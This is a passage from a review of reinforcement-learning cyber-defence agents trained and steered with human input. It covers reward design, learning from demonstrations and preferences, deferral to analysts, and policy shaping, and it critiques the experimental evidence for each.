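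Bates and colleagues also conclude that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly. In MiniCAGE, the defender trained on sparse positive rewards made 66 restores in 100 steps and the standard defender made 86, so neither was sparing by a working company's standards. The standard defender also seems to have been a weak baseline. Under the CAGE 2 formula, its restores alone would lose 86 points, whereas the best competition entry lost fewer than 17 against a different scripted attacker. The experiment used untuned default training settings, so it supports sparse rewards as a good first choice but doesn't show that they beat a well-trained agent with a dense reward.

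Designers can add guidance without changing which policy is best. They choose a function Φ that says how good each state is, and add a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Suppose Φ is minus the number of compromised machines and γ is 1. Cleaning a machine then earns 1 point and losing it again costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by letting the intruder back in to repeat the clean-up. A flat bonus for each clean-up would reward exactly that. Bates and colleagues regard it as an open question whether designers can build such a function when the defender sees only part of the network.

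### Asking a language model for the numbers

*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* used Claude Sonnet 4 to set the reward values. In CyberWheel, the defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The experts' reward subtracted 20 points per decoy. When the researchers asked for a more "proactive" defender, the model instead added 20 points per decoy, plus 2 points for every later step, and subtracted 5 for doing nothing. This rewards decoys whether or not they fool anyone. The researchers then asked for a version that still penalised decoys, and the model subtracted 5 points for each.

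The model also generated values for the attacker's actions, to represent an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker. These values changed only the scores, and the scripted attacker behaved the same way throughout, so the experiment compared nine reward settings against one opponent. It measured how many steps passed before the first impact in 95% of episodes. The experts' settings gave 15 steps, and the eight settings that included the model's values gave 10 to 18. The best setting combined the second proactive reward with the "stealthy" values.

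Each figure depends on the two or three worst of the 50 test episodes per setting, so a gap of three steps is weak evidence. The paper recommends switching defenders to suit the type of attacker, but its experiment tested only one attacker behaviour, so it can't support that recommendation.

The language model mostly changed where people used their judgement, rather than replacing it. People wrote the character descriptions, supplied the starting values, revised the prompt and chose the measure of success. Describing a behaviour is probably easier than choosing twenty numbers, though the paper did not measure the time saved. The paper leaves for future work a model that revises the reward based on the trained agent's behaviour. Such a model would take over more of the job, but someone would still have to decide how many compromised office computers are as bad as one lost server.

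### Demonstrating the task

A demonstration is a list of situations, each paired with the expert's action. The simplest way to use it, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to minimise −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the expert's action a in situation s. If an analyst isolated a server, raising the policy's probability of that action from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces the loss from 2.3 to 0.1.

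A deep Q-network needs a different rule because it estimates returns, not probabilities. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, use a margin loss to train drones that defend an airport:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

Here m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose an agent defending a network uses the same rule, the expert isolates a server, and the agent estimates values of −5.0 for isolating it and −4.8 for restoring it. The loss is (−4.8 + 0.8) − (−5.0) = 1.0. It falls to zero only when the estimate for isolating exceeds every other action's by at least 0.8. The agent also continues its ordinary Q-learning updates, so it can still learn to do better than the expert.

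Demonstrations cover only the situations the expert encounters. An analyst who stops an intruder on the first machine leaves no example of what to do when the intruder holds three subnets, a situation that a less skilled agent may soon face. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that the agent can also copy an expert's bad habits.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applies imitation to the narrower job of choosing which information to show an analyst investigating an alert. The assistant learns from past investigations which kinds of context, such as packet counts or payload details, analysts requested for similar alerts. During training, a second network learns to tell the analysts' choices from the assistant's, and the assistant earns a reward when that network classifies its choices as an analyst's.

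ContextBuddy learned from RL agents that simulated analysts, because labelled SOC data and willing experts are scarce. These agents requested groups of features from two public intrusion datasets and were rewarded for correct and confident classifications. Working with ContextBuddy raised their F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. In about 15 cases, a simulated analyst switched from a correct classification to a wrong one because the suggested context increased its confidence in the wrong one.

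Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, then tried the assistant. Each classified four alerts in each of three conditions, for 52 decisions per condition.

| Condition | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All features, no assistant | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only the features the assistant chose | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| The assistant's choice, with the option to change it | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

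Participants made 11 more correct decisions in the second condition, and they also did better than the assistant alone, which scored 75%. The whole gain disappeared in the third condition. That condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, but participants also struggled when the full data and the selected data pointed to different answers. Singh and colleagues deliberately chose a mix of easy and confusing alerts, so the percentages don't predict performance on a normal shift. The study suggests that a good selection of evidence helps novices, but it can't show whether ContextBuddy would learn anything useful from real analysts or help them.

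### Rating actions

Rating an action takes less effort than demonstrating one. For example, when the agent isolates a laptop, the analyst clicks "good" or "bad", and the software stores the rating with the situation and the action. In the simplest scheme, the agent trains on r + βh, where r is the ordinary reward, h is the analyst's rating (+1 or −1), and β is the weight given to that rating. Because nobody can rate millions of steps, developers often train a model to predict h for the unrated ones.

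Human trainers tend to give more positive marks than negative ones, according to Retzlaff and colleagues, which can teach an agent to waste time. Suppose an analyst gives one point for each action they approve. An agent that runs nine harmless checks before isolating the machine and ending the incident earns 10 points, while one that isolates it immediately earns 1. One remedy is to treat each mark as an estimate of the action's advantage over the alternatives, rather than as a reward to accumulate.

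A bad mark also doesn't show the agent what it should have done. Retzlaff and colleagues describe experiments from other fields in which agents learned considerably faster when trainers added a situation where the action would have been right. In cyber defence, an analyst might mark the isolation of a server as bad but add that it would have been good if the server had not been in the middle of a planned migration.

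Ratings are least useful for missed attacks. An analyst who doesn't notice an intrusion can't give the agent a low rating for ignoring it, and software that treats silence as approval reinforces the mistake.

### Comparing pairs of behaviours

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to give either a score. The software shows an analyst two recordings, A and B, and stores the choice. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers A as

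P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that a neural network called the reward model assigns to the two recordings. Suppose the agent contains an intruder quickly in A, which has a reward of 5, and takes longer in B, which has a reward of 3. The difference is 2, and 1 / (1 + e⁻²) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that analysts will prefer A 88% of the time. If the rewards are equal, it predicts an even split, and if A's reward is higher by 4, it predicts 98%.

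Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the analyst chooses A, as expected, the update widens the gap between the two rewards with a strength of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the analyst chooses B, the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much. The agent then learns by ordinary RL, often PPO, with the reward model in place of a written formula. ChatGPT's developers used this approach because nobody could write a formula for a good answer.

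Pairwise comparisons are harder to use in a SOC because real attacks are rare. If one recording in 1,000 contains an attack, only about two of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs will include one. At two minutes per pair, an analyst would spend 33 hours comparing them all. Developers can show simulated attacks instead, but the reward model then learns the simulator's errors too. They can also select the pairs on which the reward model is least certain, which saves time but can't supply attacks that nobody recorded.

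Analysts also judge the agent's actions before the outcomes are known. Suppose one recording shows the agent isolating a file server, and the other shows it watching the server for longer. The analyst may prefer the second because nobody lost access to their files. If the company discovers three weeks later that the intruder copied customer records from the server, the reward model will already have learned from a mistaken preference. The software would need to keep the recordings and have the analyst compare them again once investigators know what happened.

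The formula also cannot distinguish disagreement from indifference. If five analysts always favour immediate isolation and five always favour keeping a service running, the best fit gives both responses the same reward, although none of the ten analysts thinks they are equally good. More answers from the same people won't help. The organisation has to decide which priority applies to which machines, or train separate reward models for them.

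### Correcting the agent as it acts

A person can correct the agent by taking over when it is about to make a mistake. The software records the situation and the person's action, and the agent trains on the pair as it would on a demonstration. Unlike demonstrations, corrections come from situations the agent reaches by itself, including those a skilled expert would have avoided. The records can also help an agent learn when to hand a decision over to a person.

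Islam and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of corrections with demonstrations, using a simulation in which five drones had to intercept an intruder before it reached an airport's restricted zone. Eleven people recorded 500 full demonstrations and 500 episodes in which they corrected an already trained agent. In the harder of two scenarios, an agent that learned from the corrections passed 80% success within 1,000 episodes, while one that learned from scratch needed at least 5,000.

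Full demonstrations helped significantly less than corrections, but they did help, even though people succeeded in only 64% of their own attempts. Part of the corrections' advantage may have come from the trained agent, which did much of the flying in the corrected episodes. The agent's flying can't explain all of it, because corrections also beat 500 demonstrations by a trained agent alone. The 1,000 episodes leave out the training of the agent that people corrected, so the total saving is smaller than it looks. People reported less mental demand and time pressure when they worked with the agent than when they controlled every drone.

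The drones could only turn left or right, and each episode soon ended in a clear success or failure. A network defender has far more actions to choose from and may never learn whether its choices were right. The study supports trying corrections in network defence, but the benefit there may differ in size.

Giving corrections takes analysts almost no extra effort if the software collects them from normal work. *Automatic Classification of Security Alerts in SOC* (Domingues, 2025) tested this in the working SOC of the company ArtResilia. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) predicted each alert's priority and category, and a PPO agent adjusted the predictions. When an analyst closed the ticket, their final labels went back to the PPO agent, which earned points for correctly recognising false alarms and lost points for each wrong label.

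Over 15 days and 519 alerts, accuracy declined slightly. The system gave the right priority to 47% of alerts and the right category to 41%, and it recognised only 13% of the most urgent ones. In earlier offline tests, the random forest alone had reached 90% accuracy on both labels. That figure was probably too high, because Domingues duplicated examples from the rarer categories before splitting the data, so copies could appear in both the training set and the test set.

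Domingues attributes the lack of improvement mainly to the short trial. Untidy feedback also contributed, with 79 of the 212 logged training tasks failing because of problems such as stray spaces, different capitalisation and unfamiliar category names. The trial didn't compare the system with the random forest alone on the same live alerts, so it can't show whether the corrections helped or did harm. An attacker who can tamper with closed tickets can also poison the training of any system that learns from them automatically.

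Almost no published network-defence agent has learned from working operators' feedback. Domingues's system did, but it only labels alerts and takes no defensive action. ContextBuddy learned from simulated analysts, the "expert" in *Ask the Expert* is a language model, and the defenders in the CAGE challenges learned from rewards calculated by a formula. The case for training these agents on operators' feedback therefore depends mostly on results from other fields, where examples are plentiful and people can quickly see whether the agent succeeded.

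## How operators and agents share decisions during an attack

During an attack nobody has time to retrain the agent, so people can influence it only in ways that its designers have prepared. Researchers have worked out two of these in detail, deferral and policy shaping. With deferral, the agent handles most cases alone and passes selected ones to an analyst. With policy shaping, the agent handles every case, but the operator's priorities change how likely it is to choose each action. The evidence for both comes from simulations, and the main experiments did not include working analysts.

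### Fixed thresholds and learning to defer

The simplest handover rule uses a fixed confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the classifier labels an alert itself when it is 90% confident and passes the alert to an analyst when it is 60% confident. The rule needs no data about the analyst, and a team can adjust it by changing one number. But a classifier can be confidently wrong about an attack unlike those it trained on, and the rule doesn't account for whether the analyst would do any better.

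Learning to defer bases the handover on the person's accuracy as well as the machine's. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, and credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with formalising it as one joint problem: training a model to answer and a "rejector" to choose who answers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the best possible rule. The system incurs the model's loss if the model answers and the human's loss if it defers. If all errors are equally bad, it should defer when

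P(analyst is right | x) > max over y of P(y | x),

where x is the data about the alert and y is a possible label. The right-hand side is the probability of the likeliest label. Suppose the model is 70% confident that a script running on a server is harmless, and analysts are right about such scripts 85% of the time. The system should defer. If it is also 70% confident about some encrypted traffic, but analysts judge such traffic correctly only 60% of the time, it should keep the case. A fixed threshold would treat the two alerts alike. Analysts can beat even a model that makes perfect use of x when they know something that is not in x.

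Some security errors are much worse than others, so a system should sometimes defer to an analyst who is right less often than its model. Suppose a missed attack counts as a loss of 50 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, and the model is 95% confident an alert is harmless. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 if the system closes the alert and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if it raises an alarm. If it defers to an analyst who recognises 90% of attacks and 80% of harmless alerts, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. The system should therefore defer if the analyst's time is worth less than 0.51, the difference between raising an alarm and deferring.

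To apply either version of the rule, developers need to know how accurate the analyst is on each kind of alert. The version of the theory in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that training examples include the experts' answers, that the experts' behaviour doesn't change, and that there are no limits on their availability. Analysts also differ widely. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three SOC analysts judged the same unranked queue without seeing model scores. They escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, and agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. A deferral rule fitted to one of these analysts could be badly wrong for another.

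### Learning to Defer with Human Feedback

A rule trained once on old data doesn't improve as analysts answer new cases. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, use RL to keep adjusting the rule. Their method, Learning to Defer with Human Feedback (L2DHF), rates alerts as critical, high, medium, low or normal but takes no defensive action.

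Four classifiers first vote on an alert's severity. The system then searches a repository of alerts that analysts have already judged. If it finds an identical alert, it uses the analyst's rating. Otherwise, an RL agent either accepts the classifiers' rating or defers to the analyst.

The agent's state is a short list of severity codes, from 4 for critical to 0 for normal, with 10 for "unknown". The first entry is the classifiers' rating. Each of the next entries covers one feature of the alert. For example, the entry is 3 if the feature's value appears only in past alerts that analysts rated high, and 10 if it appears at several levels or none. Another entry gives the level whose past alerts are most similar overall. The last entry is 10 until an analyst rates the alert, and then it becomes that rating. Most of the state therefore summarises analysts' earlier answers, which also determine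 the reward.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The analyst changes the rating to critical | +9 |
| The analyst changes it to high | +7 |
| The analyst changes it to medium | +5 |
| The analyst changes it to low | +3 |
| The analyst changes it to normal | +1 |
| The analyst confirms the classifiers' rating | −5 |
| The agent doesn't defer | 0 |

In terms of immediate reward alone, the agent gains by deferring an alert that may really be critical if the chance of a correction, p, satisfies 9p > 5(1 − p), or p > 0.36. If the correction would be to normal, p must exceed 0.83. These reward values therefore steer the analyst's time towards serious alerts. However, the agent gets zero for accepting a rating whether or not it was right, so it learns nothing from an attack unless it defers the alert, which it sometimes does at random to explore.

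Jalalvand and colleagues tested the method on about 806,000 alerts from each of two public network-intrusion datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. A simulation delivered an average of 400 alerts an hour for twelve weeks. The single analyst was also simulated and worked around the clock, with 48 minutes an hour for reviews. Each review took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one, and the analyst always gave the correct label from the dataset. Alerts that the analyst had no time to review kept the classifiers' ratings.

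The first baseline was the classifiers alone. The second was the RL agent without the classifiers, which processed only 6.5% of the alerts in one dataset and 15.6% in the other. The paper calls the third baseline "learning to defer", but it used a fixed threshold, accepting a rating if at least three of the four classifiers agreed. The table shows the percentage of critical alerts that each method rated correctly. The last column combines the paper's figures for alerts that the deferral step handled and alerts it didn't reach.

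| Method | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017, alerts handled | CICIDS2017, all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 84.1% | No deferral step | 62.4% |
| Fixed threshold | 86.4% | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| L2DHF | 97.7% | 100% | 86.1% |

The paper reports relative improvements for critical alerts of 13–16% on UNSW-NB15 and 60–67% on CICIDS2017. The CICIDS2017 figures cover only the alerts that L2DHF handled, which were 63% of the critical alerts and 10% of all alerts in that dataset. Across all critical alerts in CICIDS2017, the improvement is closer to 40%, which is still large.

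Part of L2DHF's gain over the threshold may come from sorting the queue by the severity that the classifiers assigned, with the most severe alerts first. The paper describes no such sorting for the threshold, and the analyst spent more time on normal alerts when the threshold was used. A fairer test would use the same sorting with a well-chosen threshold, or compare L2DHF with a trained deferral model.

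The 37% reduction in deferrals claimed for L2DHF is a fall over time on UNSW-NB15, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500. The fixed threshold deferred fewer alerts than L2DHF on this dataset. Random exploration also became rarer during the run. Based on the published settings, random choices would have caused roughly five deferrals an hour at the start and two at the end, and this decline could explain around half of the overall fall. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF made 13 deferrals an hour throughout, compared with 16 for the fixed threshold.

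On UNSW-NB15, the system saved time by never sending the analyst alerts that the classifiers had rated normal. This did no harm there because the classifiers never mistook an attack for normal activity. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest doing the same on CICIDS2017, but in one of their comparisons on that dataset, the classifiers misjudged 21 critical alerts, rating all of them normal, so this shortcut would have hidden those attacks from the analyst.

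Real alert queues also contain far fewer attacks than the two test datasets, where about 11% and 20% of alerts were attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At 400 alerts an hour, one such alert would arrive every 25 hours, so the agent would rarely earn its larger rewards. The experiment shows that RL can learn a useful handover rule from plentiful, error-free answers, but it can't show how the rule would develop when attacks are rare and people make mistakes.

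### Tired, busy and mistaken analysts

Sending more alerts to analysts can cause a team to miss more attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects 98.4% of attacks, with a false-alarm probability of 14.3%, followed by an analyst who recognises 90% of the attacks they review. If the analyst has time to review only 12% of alerts, the team detects 97.1% of attacks and the false-alarm probability is 12.6%. If the analyst reviews every alert, the false-alarm probability falls to 0.7%, but the team detects only 88.5% of attacks, because the analyst wrongly dismisses a tenth of those the system caught (0.984 × 0.9 ≈ 0.885).

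An analyst's accuracy also changes with workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds the person's accumulated workload to the state, so the system can handle an easy case itself and save the person's attention for a harder one later. Deferral becomes a sequential problem because each handover affects how well the person will handle the next. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), deferred cases wait in a queue for an expert. The system learns how often a language model is right at each level of stated confidence, but it receives the expert's answer only after that wait. A long queue therefore delays both the decision and the learning, and an attacker could lengthen it deliberately.

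Deferral can also change the mix of cases people see. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) points out that these systems tend to defer a disproportionate share of rare, difficult cases, which may alter people's judgement. In a SOC, the rare cases are real attacks. An analyst's queue might go from almost entirely false alarms to one-third real attacks, and the analyst could become too ready to label an alert as an attack. Developers' measurements of the analyst's accuracy on the old queue would then be wrong for the new one.

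### Choosing which alerts to investigate

L2DHF sends an alert to an analyst when the alert's rating is probably wrong. *Human-in-the-loop Cyber Intrusion Detection Using Active Learning* (Kim, Dán and Zhu, 2024) describes a method that instead sends the analyst the alerts whose investigation would reveal most about whether an attack is under way. The method uses a statistical model rather than RL and includes the analyst's error rate in the calculation.

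They model an attack as a hidden Markov model, in which the attacker moves between four states that the defender can't see: safe, intrusion attempt, buffer overflow (a way of taking over a program) and denial of service (overwhelming a target so that users can't reach it). Nine types of alert can occur, each with a known probability in each state and a known false-alarm rate. The defender declares an attack when the alerts so far make it sufficiently more probable that an attack has begun than that the network is safe.

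In each 20-minute period, the software picks an alert for the analyst to investigate. The analyst answers "true" or "false" and is wrong with probability ω. The software then changes its estimates by a factor γ, which in the simplest version is

γ = 2 − 2ω.

γ is 2 when the analyst never errs and falls to 1 when the analyst is guessing (ω = 0.5), in which case the answer doesn't change the probabilities. For example, during a buffer overflow, one type of alert has a 0.33 probability of coming from the attack and a 0.43 probability of being a false alarm. If ω is 0.1, then γ is 1.8. When the analyst answers "false", the false-alarm probability for that alert rises to 0.43 × 1.8 = 0.77, and the attack probability falls to 0.33 / 1.8 = 0.18. When the analyst answers "true", the false-alarm probability falls to 0.24 and the attack probability rises to 0.59.

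Max KL, the better of Kim and colleagues' two selection rules, picks the alert whose investigation is expected to best separate the two explanations. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kim and colleagues compared Max KL with a static rule that always picks the alert type with the lowest false-alarm rate. They set both rules to raise a false detection about once in 18,000 periods, or 250 days. The table shows how much sooner Max KL detected the attack.

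| Analyst's error rate | Ordinary attacker | Stealthy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 65% |
| 10% | 72% | 64% |
| 20% | 60% | 59% |
| 30% | 35% | 49% |
| 40% | 16% | 26% |

Despite these relative gains, absolute detection rates fell steeply as the analyst made more errors. Against the stealthy attacker, Max KL detected 70% of attacks within 20 periods when the analyst was always right, 17% when the error rate was 30%, and none when it was 40%.

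Having an unreliable analyst investigate poorly chosen alerts can be worse than investigating none. When the software chose alerts at random and the analyst was wrong 40% of the time, the analyst confirmed many false alarms. The detection threshold then had to rise to keep false detections rare, so real attacks took longer to detect. Checking each confirmed alert two more times removed this harm. However, the model treats each check as independent, and an analyst fooled once by misleading evidence may well be fooled by it again.

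Analysts' skill mattered more than their numbers. Adding four investigations per period by someone with a 30% error rate helped about as much as adding one by someone with a 10% error rate. Two analysts with unequal error rates also did better than two with equal rates and the same total, because detection time depended mostly on the more skilled analyst.

The experiment used simulated analysts and an attack whose possible steps the defender knew in advance. A real attacker might take a different route or avoid triggering the alerts the software tends to select. *Boosting Cyber Resilience with Human-in-the-loop AI* (Dán, 2024) lists adaptive attackers and people's trust in the system among the open problems.

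*PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) needs no model of the attack's steps. The software requests labels only when the distribution of a classifier's scores shifts. Half of the requests are for the alerts closest to the decision threshold and half are for those that look most malicious. The software then uses the labels to extend the classifier. On two public datasets, this cut false alarms by 43% and 21% compared with leaving the classifier unchanged, and it needed about a fifth to a quarter as many requests as labelling random alerts at regular intervals. It also lowered recall, the share of attack activity the classifier caught, by about ten percentage points. The labels again came from the datasets rather than from analysts, so the results assume that every label is correct.

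### Policy shaping

Deferral gives people control over individual cases, but it needs someone to be available for each one. With policy shaping, an operator can state a priority once and let the agent apply it to every action. Mujtaba and colleagues, who work at the US company Kitware, start with an ordinary PPO defender and leave its neural network unchanged. At each step they mix its action probabilities with those of a second policy that represents the operator's priorities:

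π = (1 − α) π_RL + α π_align

Here π_RL is the trained policy, π_align is the alignment policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an intruder is on the database server. The trained policy assigns a probability of 0.10 to restoring that server, and the alignment policy assigns 0.70. With α at 0.5, the new probability is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.40. Raising α from 0 to 1 takes the agent from ignoring the operator's priorities to following only those priorities.

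The alignment policy doesn't need training. It scores every action for confidentiality, integrity and availability, using three extra servers that come from a version of CAGE 2 modified by Cadet and colleagues (2025). The authentication and database servers count towards confidentiality, the authentication and front-end servers towards integrity, and all three towards availability. An action earns points when it prevents or repairs damage to one of the servers that count. The formula then measures the distance d between the action's scores and the best attainable scores,

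d = √(Σ (score − best score)²),

and makes the action's probability proportional to e^−d.

Suppose, for example, that the operator cares about confidentiality and integrity, intruders hold several machines, and the best score on each goal is 1. Restoring the authentication server scores 1 on both, so d is 0. Restoring the database server scores 1 on confidentiality and 0 on integrity, so d is 1. Restoring an office computer scores 0 on both, so d is 1.41. If these were the only actions, their probabilities would be 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. In the experiments, each defender pursued only one goal at a time.

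Mixing the policies makes an unwanted action less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the trained policy gives an action a probability of 0.6, the action still has a probability of at least 0.3 when α is 0.5. An organisation that wants to forbid an action therefore needs a separate rule that blocks it. Mixing can also interrupt a plan that takes several steps. At α = 0.5, the agent behaves as if it tossed a coin at each step to choose which policy to follow. For example, the agent must monitor a machine before removing a malicious process from it, and it may switch to the other policy between those two steps.

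A fixed α also weakens general defence somewhat when nobody is attacking the priority servers. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive rule that sets α to 1 while the agent observes damage to a relevant server and to 0 otherwise. The rule reacts only after damage has occurred, and the agent observes that damage one step late. This may be acceptable for a service that can restart, but it is a serious weakness for confidentiality, because restoring a database server doesn't take copied records back from the attacker. The scoring hides this problem, since repairing a damaged server earns credit for confidentiality just as preventing the damage does.

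### Results on 16 to 61 machines

The tests used simulated networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts, with episodes of 200 to 500 steps. The comparison method was reward shaping, which adds a bonus during training whenever the defender takes an action that serves the chosen goal. The main measure was an alignment score, the share of steps on which the defender took such an action.

Reward shaping reached an average alignment score of about 0.91 on the smallest network, but on the largest it scored only 0.06 for confidentiality, 0.21 for integrity and 0 for availability. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too weak a signal as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. On a network of 46 machines, against an attacker that went straight for its target, reward shaping still scored above 0.9 for confidentiality and integrity but only 0.10 for availability.

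Policy shaping kept its scores on every network, with 1.00 at α = 1 and about 0.51 at α = 0.5. The adaptive rule scored about 0.52, practically the same as α = 0.5 on this measure. The score for α = 0.5 follows almost directly from the formula, since the trained policy scored 0, the alignment policy scored 1, and the agent followed each about half the time.

The alignment score is a poor guide to how well a defender protects the servers. The experiments also measured damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with confidentiality weighted at 60%. Each cell below gives the alignment score, then the damage (lower is better).

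| Method | Confidentiality, 16 hosts | Confidentiality, 61 hosts | Availability, 16 hosts | Availability, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 0 / 0.61 | 0 / 0.61 | 0 / 0.61 | 0 / 0.61 |
| Reward shaping | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.06 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.61 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 0.53 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.53 / 0.15 | 0.51 / 0.14 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 1.00 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.08 |
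| Adaptive rule | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.08 |

For confidentiality on the largest network, reward shaping scored almost zero on the first alignment measure but allowed only slightly more damage than the other methods. For availability, its drop in alignment did come with a real increase in damage. The adaptive rule prevented about as much damage as α = 1 with half the alignment score, because it acted on the priority servers when they needed defending.

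All the methods lowered the standard CAGE 2 reward. On 16 machines with a confidentiality goal, the trained policy alone scored −588, reward shaping scored −723, the adaptive rule scored −970, and α = 1, which gives the operator's priorities complete control, scored −3,648. A defender that only monitored the network scored −3,199, so complete control was worse for the rest of the network than monitoring alone. On 61 machines with an availability goal, even the adaptive rule did worse than monitoring alone, at −17,074 against −9,248. This may be because an attacker driven off the priority servers spent more time on machines that count towards the reward.

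The adaptive rule's advantage was clearest when the attacker ignored the priority servers. Against that attacker on the smallest network, it scored between −716 and −731, about the same as the trained policy, while a fixed α of 0.5 scored between −804 and −817. A rule that reacted to early signs of an intrusion might do better still, though false alarms would also make it switch.

These experiments show that a setting can redirect a trained agent, but no operators took part. It therefore remains unknown whether people can, during an attack and under pressure, choose a good goal, adjust α well and decide which servers matter.

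### Workload, delay, retraining and mistakes

The designs need a person's attention at different moments, and a mistake by that person spreads in different ways.

| | L2DHF | Max KL investigations | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's workload | 13–14 alerts an hour on average in the tests | One alert every 20 minutes in the main tests | Choosing priorities and keeping them up to date |
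| Delay | A deferred alert waits for the analyst | Detection may need several investigations | No wait for approval, but the adaptive rule waits for damage |
| Retraining | The agent keeps learning, and the classifiers need occasional retraining | None, but someone must update the attack model | None for new priorities, but a new network size needs a new trained policy |
| If the operator is wrong | The mistake can affect later copies of the alert and the agent's learning | The answer counts for less if the assumed error rate is high | The wrong priority affects every step while it is active |

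L2DHF handles mistakes worst because, if an analyst wrongly rates an alert as normal, the repository applies that rating to every identical alert that follows, and nobody sees those alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts review an alert before the system stores its rating, or auditing the repository regularly. Stored ratings could also expire, which would create more work but limit how long a mistake lasts.

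Kim and colleagues' method makes the best use of unreliable answers if its estimate of ω is about right. If a tired analyst's error rate rises from 10% to 30% and nobody updates the estimate, the software gives the answers too much weight. A SOC could measure the error rate by adding test alerts with known answers to the queue, though these would take some of the analyst's time.

With policy shaping, setting the wrong priority is enough to cause harm. On 16 machines, the adaptive defender with an integrity goal allowed damage of 0.54, nearly as much as the unshaped policy's 0.61, because that goal doesn't cover the database server. An operator who chose integrity while the attacker was after customer records would get little protection. The operator can correct the setting at once, but only after noticing the mistake.

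Policy shaping suits attacks that move too fast for case-by-case review, as long as the organisation has agreed its priorities beforehand. Deferral is better when the right decision depends on facts the agent lacks and a few minutes' delay is tolerable. A defender could use shaping for routine actions and deferral for the few that would interrupt an important service. This combination still needs testing, since L2DHF and Max KL only choose alerts for people to review. Deferring an action such as isolating a server would also have to account for the harm done during the delay.

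### What the operator needs to have explained

An analyst who receives a deferred alert needs to know why its rating is uncertain and what evidence would settle it. L2DHF already holds some of this information and could show, for instance, that the alert's port number matches past alerts with a high rating while its duration matches normal ones. Kim and colleagues' software could show which stage of an attack the alert would confirm and how much a "true" answer would change the estimate. The interface should probably hide the classifiers' rating at first so that the analyst can judge the alert independently.

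An operator using policy shaping has to understand what a setting is likely to do. "α = 0.5" means little during an incident. A more useful display would show which actions a change makes more or less likely, which machines would get less protection, and the expected harm to the rest of the network. With the adaptive rule, the operator also needs to see which policy is active and which observation caused the switch. Otherwise, if the defender suddenly starts restoring servers, the operator could mistake this for a malfunction.

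Existing explanation methods are mostly useful for answering developers' questions. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, studied three CAGE 2 defenders by removing one type of information at a time. The PPO defender trained against the Meander attacker had an average reward of −17.7, which fell to −781 without information about the attacker's access to machines and to −44.7 without information about scans. Their SHAP analysis, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, also ranked access first and scans second for all three defenders.

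These results help a developer check that a defender responds to intrusions rather than to a quirk of the simulator. They don't show an operator why the agent would restore a particular server now, or what would happen if it didn't. Another part of the study comes closer to an explanation that people can use. Foley and colleagues diagrammed the attackers' first four moves and found that an attacker that scans two different machines in that time is Meander. This simple rule identified the attacker correctly in every test, whereas the neural network previously used for the job never recognised Meander from those four moves. An analyst could check such a rule against the logs in seconds, although Foley and colleagues didn't test any of their explanations on operators.

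## What experiments show about human-agent defence teams

Deferral and policy shaping both assume that a person and an agent can defend a network better together than either would alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. This requires more than the agent helping the person. Suppose an analyst judges 70% of alerts correctly alone, an agent judges 90% correctly alone, and the analyst reaches 80% with the agent's advice. The agent has helped the analyst, but the company would do better to leave the alerts to the agent.

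If a higher score is better, complementarity means

team > max(person alone, agent alone),

whereas a helpful agent only needs the team to beat the person alone. An experiment can show complementarity only if it measures all three, on the same task and with the same time available.

### Where a team's advantage could come from

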